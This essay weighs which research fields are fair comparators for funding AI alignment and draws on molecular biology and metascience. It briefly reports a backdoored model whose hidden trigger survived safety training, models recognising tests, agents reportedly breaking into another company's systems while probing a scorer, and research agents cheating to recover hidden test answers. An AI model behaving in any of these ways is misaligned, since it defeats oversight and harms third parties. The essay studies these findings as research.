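# Which research fields are fair comparisons for AI alignment research

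## What a comparator field is and why alignment research needs one

AI alignment research is work on making advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching them. It is a young field, and the people who fund it and work in it often look for advice in older fields, such as molecular biology, cryptography and the wartime bomb projects. A comparator field is one whose record people use to predict or advise another field. Much of the advice is about how to divide effort, and it changes a good deal with the comparator.

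A foundation with 20 million dollars to spend on alignment over three years could give five million each to four large teams with established methods, or half a million each to forty small groups, most of them pursuing ideas that the large teams think are wrong or premature. If it funded bridges, it could look up how each kind of grant had done before. Alignment has little such record, because nobody has yet shown how to keep control of systems more capable than their supervisors, so nobody knows which style of funding will achieve that.

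### The kinds of work, and how much of each

The most detailed survey of the field is Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety. Its third edition covers the twelve months to 30 November 2025 and sorts some 700 to 800 papers and posts into roughly 70 research agendas. A research agenda is a line of work with its own problem, methods and account of how success would help. In practice the boundaries are blurry, and sometimes work is grouped into an agenda only because the same people keep collaborating.

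The table adds up the outputs listed under each agenda. Some outputs appear under more than one, so the totals are rough.

| Kind of work | What the researchers do | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | Train, filter or monitor a model by its behaviour, mostly without looking inside | 222 |
| White-box safety (interpretability) | Work out what a model is computing from its internal activity | 202 |
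| Evaluations | Test what a model can do, and try to make it misbehave | 183 |
| Theory | Define and prove things about agents, goals and oversight | 65 |
| Multi-agent work | Study many AI systems and people acting together | 62 |
| AI supervising AI | Have models check, explain or argue against other models | 25 |
| Safety by construction | Design systems that come with guarantees, or that don't pursue goals at all | 13 |

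Two agendas from the first row show how much the assumptions can differ. In iterative alignment, which the large companies already practise, developers adjust a model, look at its outputs and adjust it again. The case for it depends on several assumptions, including that a model won't deceive skilfully at its first attempt. Control researchers instead assume that the model is already working against them, and they look for procedures that get useful work out of it while preventing sabotage.

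By these counts no single agenda dominates. The largest, red-teaming (attacking current models to see how they fail), has 57 outputs, and the five largest account for about a quarter of the total. The field looks much more concentrated in a newer count. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 on safety. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72 percent of the safety papers.

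Both counts can be right because they use different categories and sources. Silva treats interpretability as practically one category, while Arb Research splits it into fourteen agendas, and broader categories always show more concentration. Silva counted only papers in the main programme of each conference and found two on control in six years. Arb Research, which also reads blog posts and preprints, lists 22 outputs on control in one year.

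Headcounts give yet another picture of the field, which depends on who is counted. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists 68 active technical organisations with the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff, up from an estimated 300 in 2022. More than half of the organisations have five people or fewer, which suggests a scattered field. But Arb Research puts the staff working on iterative alignment at more than 500 "in some sense", nearly all of them in company teams that finish and polish models. The post's headcount can include few of them, because it counts only 40 people at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. If the rest were added, iterative alignment would employ nearly as many people as all the other agendas together.

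So how concentrated alignment research appears depends on whether one counts papers or people. Concentration properly means the share of a field's people and money that goes to its few largest agendas, but none of these counts includes the money.

There is much less doubt that the field is growing, though its growth rate is uncertain. Arb Research estimates around 20 percent a year, and the forum headcount fits a 21 percent annual rise in staff. The number of conference papers rose far faster. Silva found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5 percent of all accepted papers), 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). Presumably many of those papers come from academics outside safety organisations, and commenters on the headcount complained that it missed these people.

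Even the boundary of the field is a choice. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped 6,442 papers and found two largely separate camps, safety and ethics, that disagree on what alignment means. Silva could match 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, and only 27 percent of those met Silva's narrower definition. Most of the rest were about the reliability of ordinary models or about general machine learning.

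### Whether the field is too concentrated

John Wentworth, a theorist who studies how different minds come to share the same concepts, argues that alignment researchers work where progress is easy. He blames selection more than laziness. Researchers who take on the hardest part of the problem tend to get stuck and have nothing to show funders, while those who take on easier parts publish, hire and train students. After a few years, most of the field is working on easier parts.

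MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, describes itself differently, as backing a "diverse portfolio" of agendas that might prove useful in different scenarios. It said this in reply to another critic, who thought AI-assisted science would soon overtake most of the agendas on its list. The portfolio, which included Wentworth's own research, has covered tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability, AI systems without goals of their own, governance, and theory meant to hold for any kind of AI.

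Agent foundations, the attempt to put ideas like agency and goals into mathematics, shrank as a share of safety papers at conferences because the rest of the field grew. In Silva's count, its share fell from 17.6 percent in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025, while the number of papers went from about six to about eight. The falling share seems to fit the charge, and Wentworth would expect it, but Silva favours a more ordinary explanation, that companies released chat models and researchers went to work on attacking and repairing them. Conference data also leave out work that theorists publish on forums.

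The MATS reply doesn't settle the matter either. A programme can offer a varied list while most of its participants, and most of the jobs afterwards, sit at one end of it. More importantly, a varied list of methods may still rest on a single assumption. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, work through the arithmetic:

- One technique that fails 1 percent of the time leaves a 1 percent risk.
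- Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time, independently, and where any one of them is enough for safety, leave a risk of one in ten billion.
- Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time, and always together, leave a risk of 10 percent. The other nine added nothing.

Real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose that half of each technique's 10 percent chance of failure comes from one assumption that all ten share. Then the whole stack fails about one time in twenty, and adding more techniques of the same kind won't help. This is correlated failure, in which several approaches fail together because they share an assumption.

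Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, or models that learn early on to fake good behaviour. They tentatively found that many of the conditions threaten several techniques at once. They acknowledge that the comparison is theoretical, since nobody can yet observe these failures in the systems that matter. If this finding holds, funders should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the others, even if it is less reliable.

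Counting grants is therefore a poor way for the foundation with 20 million dollars to judge diversity. Forty small groups that all assume deception will be easy to spot are less diverse than four large ones that disagree about it. Diversity depends on both how many agendas a field pursues and how different their assumptions are, and the second is much harder to measure.

### Why the field's own record is not enough

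Alignment research does have some results. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay of its author's impressions, argues that as models became more capable, they also became better aligned on several measures, including compliance with their written specifications. It adds that the improvement doesn't match the higher stakes, and that resistance to deliberate attack remains unsolved. Dung and Mai cite an experiment that also suggests that current methods have limits. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appeared in a prompt. The standard training methods, even in combination, could fail to remove this behavior.

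It is also unclear how far the existing results can be trusted. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a preregistered plan to check at least 30 alignment papers for signs of good scientific practice. The reported results are consistent with its prediction that the field largely lacks organised, independent verification. Thirty papers is a small sample, but a funder who wants to know which past grants worked would mostly be relying on the grantees' own accounts.

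Even a well-verified record would only cover success with today's models. It could show that a method made a chatbot more honest this year, but not whether large or small teams are more likely to find something that still works on much more capable systems, which is what the foundation is trying to fund.

### Base rates and the choice of class

Metascience is the empirical study of how people organise, fund and carry out research, and of what makes it succeed. Metascientists count things like papers, citations, grants and team sizes across thousands of projects to find patterns that a single researcher couldn't see from inside one laboratory. Their best-known data come from biomedicine. Applying their findings to alignment means assuming that alignment is similar enough to the field they came from.

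The assumption raises an old problem in statistics. A base rate is how often something happens in a set of past cases, called the reference class. To estimate the chance of an outcome in a new case, people place the case in a reference class and use the proportion of that class that had the outcome. But the new case belongs to many classes at once. The logician John Venn pointed this out in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach later named it the problem of the reference class.

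Suppose a commuter wants to know whether tomorrow's 8:10 train will be late. Tomorrow is a Monday, and snow is forecast. On this line, 10 percent of all trains run late, compared with 15 percent on Mondays and 40 percent on snowy days. Snowy Mondays are the closest match, but the records include only three, and the train was late on two of them. All these figures are correct, but the broad classes contain many cases that don't much resemble tomorrow, and the class that does resemble it has almost no cases.

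It helps to ask which features affect how often an outcome occurs. For train delays, years of records can show that snow matters and the colour of the driver's tie doesn't. With research fields, there are few cases, so people can disagree for a long time about which features matter.

Alignment research is a young science without settled concepts, like early molecular biology. It also tries to build defences against something that may actively look for holes in them, like cryptography, and on some views it is trying to meet a deadline, like the Manhattan Project. All three descriptions are fair, but they put alignment in classes with different base rates, so a funder's choice of comparison largely determines the conclusion they reach.

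### Three questions to put to each field

A comparator is useful to the foundation only if its history bears on the decision. That comes down to asking the same things of every field:

- **Did diversity pay?** Did the solution come from an agenda that a funder backing only the leading approaches would have dropped? It isn't enough that many agendas existed. Nearly every field has some, and what matters is whether the field would have done worse without the unfashionable ones.
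- **Did concentration pay?** Did putting most of the people and money into a few agendas get a result that scattered groups couldn't have reached, for instance because the work needed expensive equipment or a large team? Here too the comparison is with what would have happened otherwise, and historians can only estimate that.
- **Did the result come in time?** A timely breakthrough is a solution that arrives before the date at which it is needed. Most sciences never had such a date. A field that took forty years to get the right answer counts as a triumph in the textbooks, and could still be a discouraging precedent for people who think they have ten.

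A field may benefit from a diversity of approaches while nobody knows which one is right, and then from concentrating its effort once somebody does. So it matters which period of a comparator's history we look at, and whether alignment is at the same stage.

### The attempts that nobody remembers

Survivorship bias can distort the answers for every field. It is the error of drawing lessons only from the fields or projects that people remember because they succeeded.

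Imagine that over a century 200 small groups each back an idea that their colleagues think is hopeless, and that four of them, or 2 percent, turn out to be right. Those four get biographies and prizes, so someone who reads the biographies will conclude that stubborn outsiders tend to win. Funding such groups may still be worthwhile if their ideas are cheap to try and the successes are large enough, but a funder can't judge that from the biographies, because they leave out the other 196 groups.

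The bias probably affects the two sides of the foundation's decision unequally. A failed government programme that cost billions leaves behind budgets, hearings and angry newspaper articles, while three people who spend two years on a bad idea leave only an unfinished draft. The historical record therefore likely overstates the success of small, eccentric bets more than that of large ones, so arguments for diversity should be discounted more for this bias than arguments for concentration.

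It also affects which comparators people propose. They suggest molecular biology because it succeeded. Hardly anybody suggests a field that faded away, partly because few people can name one.

The remedy is to list the attempts before anyone knows how they turned out, and then count the failures along with the successes. Few of the older fields have such a list. Alignment has the start of one, since Arb Research includes a "graveyard" of inactive agendas in its annual review. But Arb acknowledges that the review mostly catches "legible work on legible problems", the sort that people can already write a paper about, so small, strange projects that never produced a paper can still go unrecorded.

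## Which features a comparator should share with alignment research

With so few research fields to compare, people have to reason about which features matter. A useful test is whether changing a feature would change the advice to a funder who is choosing between many agendas and few. Seven features seem to pass it:

1. How quickly and reliably do researchers find out that an approach doesn't work?
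2. Can an opponent, or the system under study, defeat the test?
3. Is the goal to make something happen, or to show that something never will?
4. Is there a deadline?
5. Does anyone know the basic principles?
6. Who pays, and what do they want?
7. Does the object of study change while people work on it?

The list is a judgement, and the items overlap. No older field is likely to match alignment on all seven.

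### Speed and reliability of feedback

Feedback is evidence from experiment or use that shows researchers whether an approach works. When it is fast and reliable, a funder can start many projects, drop the failures within months and move the money to the rest. Backing a single wrong idea also wastes fairly little money, because the mistake soon shows. When feedback is slow or misleading, a field can spend decades on a wrong idea, so funding competing approaches is more valuable as insurance. It is also harder to benefit from, because the funder can't tell which approaches deserve the money.

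*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) compares alignment with ordinary AI development. A company that wants a model to be better at mathematics trains it, scores it on test problems, adjusts the training and repeats. The equivalent for alignment would be to put a very capable model where it could do serious harm and see whether it does any. Nobody can do that safely, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results predict what the very capable model would do in that situation.

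Physicists have made large errors of judgement too. In the nineteenth century they widely accepted the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. That error did little harm, even though it lasted for decades. In alignment, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

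Feedback on today's models is better because millions of people use them and notice faults. Incidents also provide feedback. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), AI agents the company was testing in July 2026 very probably broke into another company's systems without authorisation. Researchers once had to rely on thought experiments to argue that agents might go this far beyond their task, but now they have the logs of a real case.

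But the other company made the attack public before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so the warning came after the damage. Also, although a break-in shows that a safeguard failed, a month without reported incidents doesn't show that the safeguards worked, because failures may have gone unnoticed. Feedback has probably improved most for failures that are obvious enough for outsiders to hear about.

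### Tests that the system can defeat

A language model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, unlike a bridge, which carries the same weight whether or not anyone is inspecting it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. The classifier scored above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models studied, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

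This doesn't show that the models act on the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats detecting a test and behaving differently in it as separate questions. It warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model too often stated that it was in a test.

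Developers are making their tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was tested in a simulation of everyday use, three measures of evaluation awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use, much closer than in traditional tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that another developer's model mentioned being tested about as often in most safety tests as in ordinary use. The exception was tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its rules. The report adds that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

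A system can also target the test itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the July break-in and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation*, 2026).

Passing a test is weaker evidence when the thing being tested can adapt, particularly if everyone has used the same test for years. This is a reason to fund several independent groups to attack a system in different ways, but a weaker reason to fund many different defences. A defence that only its inventors have attacked has barely been tested, and forty defences would leave few attackers for each. A field with opponents may therefore do best with diverse attacks on a few defences. This is one reason the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's comparison of alignment with adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs built to fool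 a model) deserves attention.

### Showing that something never happens

Much of the case for diversity rests on the chance that at least one of many groups succeeds. If *n* independent groups each have a chance *p* of success, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Forty groups with a 2 percent chance each give the field a 55 percent chance. A medical researcher can reason this way about a vaccine, because one that works is enough and the failures cost only money.

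The reasoning assumes that people will recognise the success and that the failures do no harm. Both assumptions can be false in alignment. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence problem", meaning that researchers have to show, with very high confidence, that an unacceptable failure won't occur. A system that behaves well 99.9 percent of the time may still fail catastrophically in the remaining 0.1 percent.

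It takes a lot of testing to rule out rare failures. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the probability that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 trials without a failure are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and similar evidence for a rate below one in a million takes 3 million trials. This holds only if the trials resemble real use and the system doesn't behave differently during them.

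Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody could fly a new aircraft for the 3 billion hours needed to demonstrate this, and Navaie notes that the figure is a target for the safety argument, not a measured rate. He doesn't propose a similar number for alignment, which lacks the failure statistics, well-defined ways of failing and stable systems that would make such a number meaningful.

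Confidence then has to come partly from independent people trying and failing to break a claim. This seems rare. Navaie has so far reported a pilot of ten papers from his planned study, and none of them cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim. The 95 percent interval for the share of papers in the wider literature that cite any of these is 0 to 27.8 percent.

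Navaie coded all ten papers himself, so we don't know how consistently another reader would apply his criteria, and the interval doesn't account for that. The pilot also looked only for checks that the papers cite, so it missed any that came after publication. Even so, citing an independent check is probably uncommon. If a quarter of alignment papers did so, a random sample of ten would include none of them only about 6 percent of the time.

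In the pilot, nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously. But only the four on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results. The six on training from human feedback and on interpretability did not. This suggests that the foundation with 20 million dollars could pay people to check existing methods, a use of money that neither side of the diversity debate mentions much.

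### The deadline

Suppose there are five approaches to a problem, each with a 20 percent chance of working and each needing five years from a full team. A field with one team and twenty-five years can try them in turn and has a 67 percent chance of solving the problem. If the field has only five years, its chance is 20 percent with one team and 67 percent with five teams working at once.

Pursuing five approaches at once takes five times as many people as pursuing them one at a time. If the field splits one team five ways, it may not finish any of them. A deadline therefore favours pursuing several approaches in parallel when there are enough people to staff them, and concentrating on fewer when there aren't. It also lowers the value of slow, deep research, however promising.

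Forecasts made in 2026 leave the time available very uncertain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. In July, forecasts on the site Metaculus were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for the first general one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with a strong forecasting record, assuming such AI arrives before 2100.

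The dates differ partly because they rest on different definitions. The institute set a demanding standard, asking about systems that outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. OpenAI's date is a company goal, which it may miss. None of these dates is exactly the deadline for alignment research, which could fall before or after general AI appears.

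A funder who takes the range seriously has between two and 25 years. The deadline can also change. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, argues that holding back the development of more capable systems could give researchers more time. A comparator with a fixed deadline, or with none, will therefore be somewhat misleading.

### Whether anyone knows the basic principles

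Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it lacks agreed concepts and methods. The term comes from the work of Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. If alignment is pre-paradigmatic, nobody can rank its research agendas with much confidence, so a funder should spread money across them. If researchers already know the basic principles, most of the remaining work is engineering, and large teams have the advantage.

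The forum post *Disagreements about alignment* makes part of the case for the label. It argues that alignment doesn't follow the standard scientific method, so researchers may not even agree on which agendas could work. It suggests that they state their assumptions more clearly and hold conferences on the foundations of rival approaches.

*Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to rate research areas for importance and tractability, provides some evidence of such disagreement. Their ratings had a combined variance of 2.56 for feature and circuit analysis, which tries to find a model's concepts and trace how it computes with them, and 0.44 for validating and applying interpretability methods. So the specialists disagreed sharply about one of the main ways of developing these methods, but broadly agreed about the value of checking and using them. Only six to eight people rated each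 area, so the figures are rough.

On the other side, Carlsmith thinks that a lot of alignment research already looks like normal science, with experiments, competing interpretations and testable predictions. The essay *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* goes further. Its author had dismissed the field for years but changed his mind after a paper by Collin Burns and colleagues, who found a way to learn something about what a language model "knows" without human-labelled answers. He compares alignment to alchemy, powered flight and neural networks, which all failed for a long time before leading to something that worked.

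All three fields eventually succeeded, but attempts to build perpetual motion machines also failed for centuries and never succeeded. The author concedes that he doesn't know whether alignment is now making the transition from failure to success.

The label probably fits some parts of the field and not others. People who work on jailbreaks share benchmarks and can tell whether a new method beats an old one, while people who work on the theory of agency often can't. But sharing benchmarks doesn't mean that researchers know the underlying principles, since they can agree on what counts as progress and all be wrong.

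### Who pays, and what they want

A field with many independent funders tends to get some diversity of research agendas without anyone planning it, because the funders want different things. If most of the money comes from a few organisations with similar aims, agendas that don't serve those aims can disappear whatever their merits. A field with many independent funders would therefore be a poor guide to what happens in one with such concentrated funding.

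Alignment looks more like the second, since AI companies employ nearly all the people who work on iterative alignment. *What just happened?*, an essay critical of this work, argues that a pragmatic style of alignment research helped the three leading companies push towards general AI in the name of safety. On this account, little meaningful distinction remains between alignment research and research that makes models more capable.

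Carlsmith sees a more hopeful side to the overlap, because companies have strong commercial reasons to solve some of the same problems as alignment researchers. They can't automate valuable work unless they can tell whether an AI system did it properly. This helps only where the companies' interests coincide with those of alignment research. Incentives inside AI companies also affect what outsiders can see. Navaie observes that the least transparent work is increasingly commercial, and that the most capable systems are kept confidential.

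Whichever of them is right, a charity should consider which research the companies will fund anyway. Half a million dollars adds almost nothing to an agenda that hundreds of people already work on, but it might double the funding for one that has no commercial use.

### An object that keeps changing

Alignment researchers study models that companies replace within a year or two, and they most want to know about systems that don't exist yet. By contrast, a biologist who worked out how a cell copies its DNA in the 1950s could expect cells to copy it the same way a decade later.

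Two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research give mixed evidence on how well results from small models carry over to larger ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that training methods developed on small models still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging, but the largest commercial models are many more times larger than those small models.

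In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues took one of their agents' best methods from small models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they failed to extract the information the method needs from the larger model, and that a better attempt might work.

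The same problem affects methods that fail. In the second experiment, reinforcement learning (training by reward) approaches mostly failed on small models, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable ones. A funder who quickly drops failing methods would have dropped them.

One standard argument for concentration is that a field can test everything early and then keep the methods that work best. This argument is weaker when the object of study changes. Dung and Mai suggest holding some methods in reserve. If AI systems turned out to resist being shut down, for example, developers would benefit from having another training method ready. A reserve method may look like wasted money for years, and comparing alignment research with a field whose object of study stays the same will make the method look worse than it is.

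### Different parts may need different comparators

Several of these answers depended on the part of alignment in question. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work by how people judge the results.

| Kind of work | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | By a score | Reducing how often a model flatters its user |
| Normal science | By experiments, and by predictions that lead to more experiments | Working out how a model computes an answer |
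| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing | Describing how a future system might escape control |

He thinks people have a good record of judging normal science but a weak record of judging conceptual research, where disagreements last for generations, as in philosophy. Work can move from one category to the other. For example, researchers could once only argue about whether a model might pretend to be aligned, but they can now test parts of that question.

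Chen and colleagues show how fast research in the first row can progress. They chose ten failures researchers can already measure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five AI agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip and shared the scores. For all ten failures, the model trained with the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

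Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, which could learn from their failures while the humans had one attempt, and whose result was the best of roughly 150. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

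The two experiments found different effects of diversity. Wen and colleagues had nine agents train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents progressed faster and reached a better result when each began with a different research direction. When they chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas and saw no benefit, and the breadth of the search did not correlate with the score across their ten problems.

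One possible explanation is that Wen and colleagues assigned vague directions, while Chen and colleagues assigned specific proposals. Wen and colleagues had also found in earlier trials that fixing specific ideas in advance led to much worse results. If so, even a field with fast feedback gains from diversity only when researchers can change their plans.

Agents may also narrow the field without anyone intending it. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared agents' ideas with human papers from the same research areas and found that the agents' ideas covered 7.5 percent less ground. Using different models didn't help much, because their ideas often overlapped. Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents with the same training will make the same mistakes, so a thousand automated studies could provide much less evidence than they appear to.

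The agents also sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4 percent of attempts. In the other experiment, agents worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, and the researchers had predicted none of the tricks their agents found. Fast feedback is useful only while the score measures what researchers care about.

All this suggests the foundation should leave much of the first row to cheap agents and spend its money on people for the other two. It also means one comparator is unlikely to suit the whole field. A laboratory science might be a fair guide to interpretability but a poor one to arguments about systems nobody has built. A science with few decisive experiments would be a closer match for those arguments.

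The third row also matters more at the end, when someone has to use the scores and experiments to decide whether a system is safe enough to release. Carlsmith counts that decision as at least partly conceptual, so even a field that did very well in the first two rows would still depend on the kind of work in the third, where people have the weakest record of telling good work from bad.

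## Early molecular biology and the biomedical data behind metascience

Molecular biology explains heredity and other processes of life through the molecules that carry them out. The field had no name in 1930, but by 1966 researchers knew what genes are made of and how cells copy and read them. It is an attractive precedent for alignment because a small group of newcomers, many from other sciences, settled some of the largest questions in biology within a working lifetime.

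### Weaver's programme

Warren Weaver, a mathematician, took charge of the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. He thought biology was ready for the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry, and he shifted the division's money towards people who would introduce them. In a 1938 report he called this work "molecular biology", a name still in use. The historian Lily Kay estimates that the programme spent about 25 million dollars in the United States between 1932 and 1959. Max Delbrück, a German physicist, came to the California Institute of Technology in 1937 on one of the foundation's fellowships.

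Historians disagree about how much credit Weaver deserves. Kay and Robert Kohler describe him as an active manager whose choices shaped the field. Pnina Abir-Am disputed this in 1982. She argued that the foundation mainly moved techniques from physics into biology, and that people later mistook this for a plan to create a new science.

A funder that supports half of the good laboratories in a subject can list about half of the subject's discoveries in its annual reports, even if its money changed nothing. To settle the argument about Weaver, historians would need to know what his grantees would have done without him.

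### The phage group and its treaty

Delbrück wanted to study heredity in the simplest living thing he could find, and the fruit flies his hosts used seemed to him too complicated. Emory Ellis, a biochemist at the same institute, was working on phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Ellis had wanted to study viruses and cancer in animals, but he switched to phages because animals were expensive and troublesome to keep. In 1939 the two published an account of how phages multiply.

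Phage experiments are cheap and quick. A researcher mixes the virus with bacteria, spreads the mixture on a plate and counts the clear spots the next day, so testing a wrong idea may take only a few days.

In 1943 Delbrück and Salvador Luria, an Italian with a medical degree, used phage to study how bacteria become resistant to a virus. They grew many separate cultures and exposed each to the phage. Most cultures had few survivors, but some had a great many. This is expected if mutations arise by chance before exposure, because a mutant that appears early has time to leave many descendants. If contact with the virus caused resistance, every culture should have had roughly the same number of survivors.

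At that time laboratories used different viruses and different conditions, so they couldn't easily compare results. In 1944 Delbrück proposed what became known as the Phage Treaty, under which researchers would work on the same few phages and bacteria in standard conditions. From 1945 a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory in New York State, taught newcomers the shared methods.

The main steps to the genetic code didn't all come from phage:

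| Year | Result | Material |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Luria and Delbrück show that bacteria mutate before they meet a virus | Phage and bacteria |
| 1944 | Oswald Avery and colleagues use DNA to change a bacterium's inherited type | Pneumonia bacteria |
| 1952 | Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase find that a phage's DNA enters the bacterium, and most of its protein doesn't | Phage |
| 1953 | James Watson and Francis Crick propose the double helix | X-ray images and chemical data |
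| 1958 | Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl show that each new DNA molecule keeps one old strand | Bacteria |
| 1961 | Crick, Sydney Brenner and colleagues show that cells read the code three letters at a time | Phage |
| 1961–66 | Marshall Nirenberg, Har Gobind Khorana and others work out what each triplet means | Cell extracts and artificial RNA |

### Whether the people or the organism did the work

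The group recruited from several fields but kept its experiments narrow. Delbrück and Seymour Benzer came from physics, Luria from medicine and Hershey from bacteriology. Delbrück asked his colleagues to use the same handful of viruses, though *Deep Reads*, a list of book recommendations by a biologist, reports that he always told his students to avoid fashionable science.

Three of the seven results in the table came from phage experiments, and two members of the phage group, Watson and Stahl, contributed to two more. The other two came from outside the group. A funder who had backed only the phage group would have missed Avery's work and the X-ray work that Watson and Crick relied on. So diversity of research helped, at least across biology as a whole.

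The treaty also helped by narrowing what people experimented on while leaving them free to disagree about what they would find. Delbrück hoped that biology would need a new principle, like the one Niels Bohr had proposed for quantum physics, but the answer turned out to be ordinary chemistry. His mistake did little harm, because he had helped build a field in which researchers could reject his views on the basis of experiments.

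We can't cleanly separate the two causes from one case, but the organism probably mattered more than the variety of recruits. Physicists had speculated about the nature of life for years without getting far. Varied recruits brought more ideas, and they could test those ideas on phage to find out which were wrong.

In an alignment version of the treaty, researchers would agree on a few small open models and standard tests. This would make results easier to compare, but it would be riskier than it was in biology. Living things share ancestors and use almost the same genetic code, so findings from phage and bacteria had a good chance of holding in animals. Nothing similar guarantees that a finding about a small model will hold for a much larger one.

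Molecular biologists also had no deadline. The double helix came 21 years after Weaver arrived, and the full code about 34 years after. It is hard to say how much longer the winners' rivals would have taken. *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022* doubts that others would have needed more than another year or two to find the double helix. That is one person's opinion, but a rival was already working on the problem, since Linus Pauling had published an incorrect structure for DNA earlier in 1953. If the opinion is right, backing several teams saved at most a year or two, which would matter a great deal to a field with a deadline but hardly mattered to biology.

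### How cautiously scientists choose experiments

Biomedicine is now enormous, and its databases use standard names for chemicals and genes across millions of papers. This makes it the easiest field in which to measure how scientists behave.

*Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) treats biomedical knowledge as a network of molecules, in which two molecules are linked if they appear in the same document. It models science as a series of experiments that uncover this network. A cautious scientist looks for links around famous molecules, while a bold one tries to connect molecules that nobody has studied together.

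The team first worked out which choices scientists had made over 30 years. Then they tested thousands of other strategies on a supercomputer, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), an account from the university where several of them worked. One measure of efficiency was how many experiments it took to uncover important knowledge. Real scientists stayed close to central, well-studied molecules and grew more cautious as their fields aged, while the more efficient strategies became riskier over time.

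In a companion study, three of the same researchers found that scientists were six times more likely to repeat a known link than to report a new one. The ratio held steady for 25 years, even though opportunities for new work multiplied. Papers with new links earned more citations on average, and winners of major prizes wrote more such papers. But these comparisons cover only published papers, so survivorship bias probably makes seeking new links look more rewarding than it was.

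Rzhetsky and colleagues found that caution does the most damage in mature fields. In a new field, Rzhetsky told UChicago Medicine, many experiments near the centre still have a high chance of finding something. If alignment is as young as most of its researchers say, the case for funding riskier work over the obvious experiments is weaker now than it will be once the field matures.

This measure, which counts experiments, also assumes that each experiment takes about the same resources, that failures are visible, and that an established link continues to hold. Jailbreak research comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because a researcher can try hundreds of prompts in an afternoon. Research on overseeing systems more capable than their designers doesn't come close, because nobody can safely run the decisive experiment.

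The explanation for this caution may apply to alignment research better than the recommended strategy does. Young scientists who need frequent publications will choose experiments that journals are likely to accept. This pressure isn't specific to molecular biology, and it closely resembles Wentworth's complaint about alignment researchers. The science writer Ball, in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, compares the remedy to managing investments, where diversification makes riskier investments affordable. Rzhetsky and his co-authors suggest judging groups instead of individuals, so that a failed project doesn't end one member's career.

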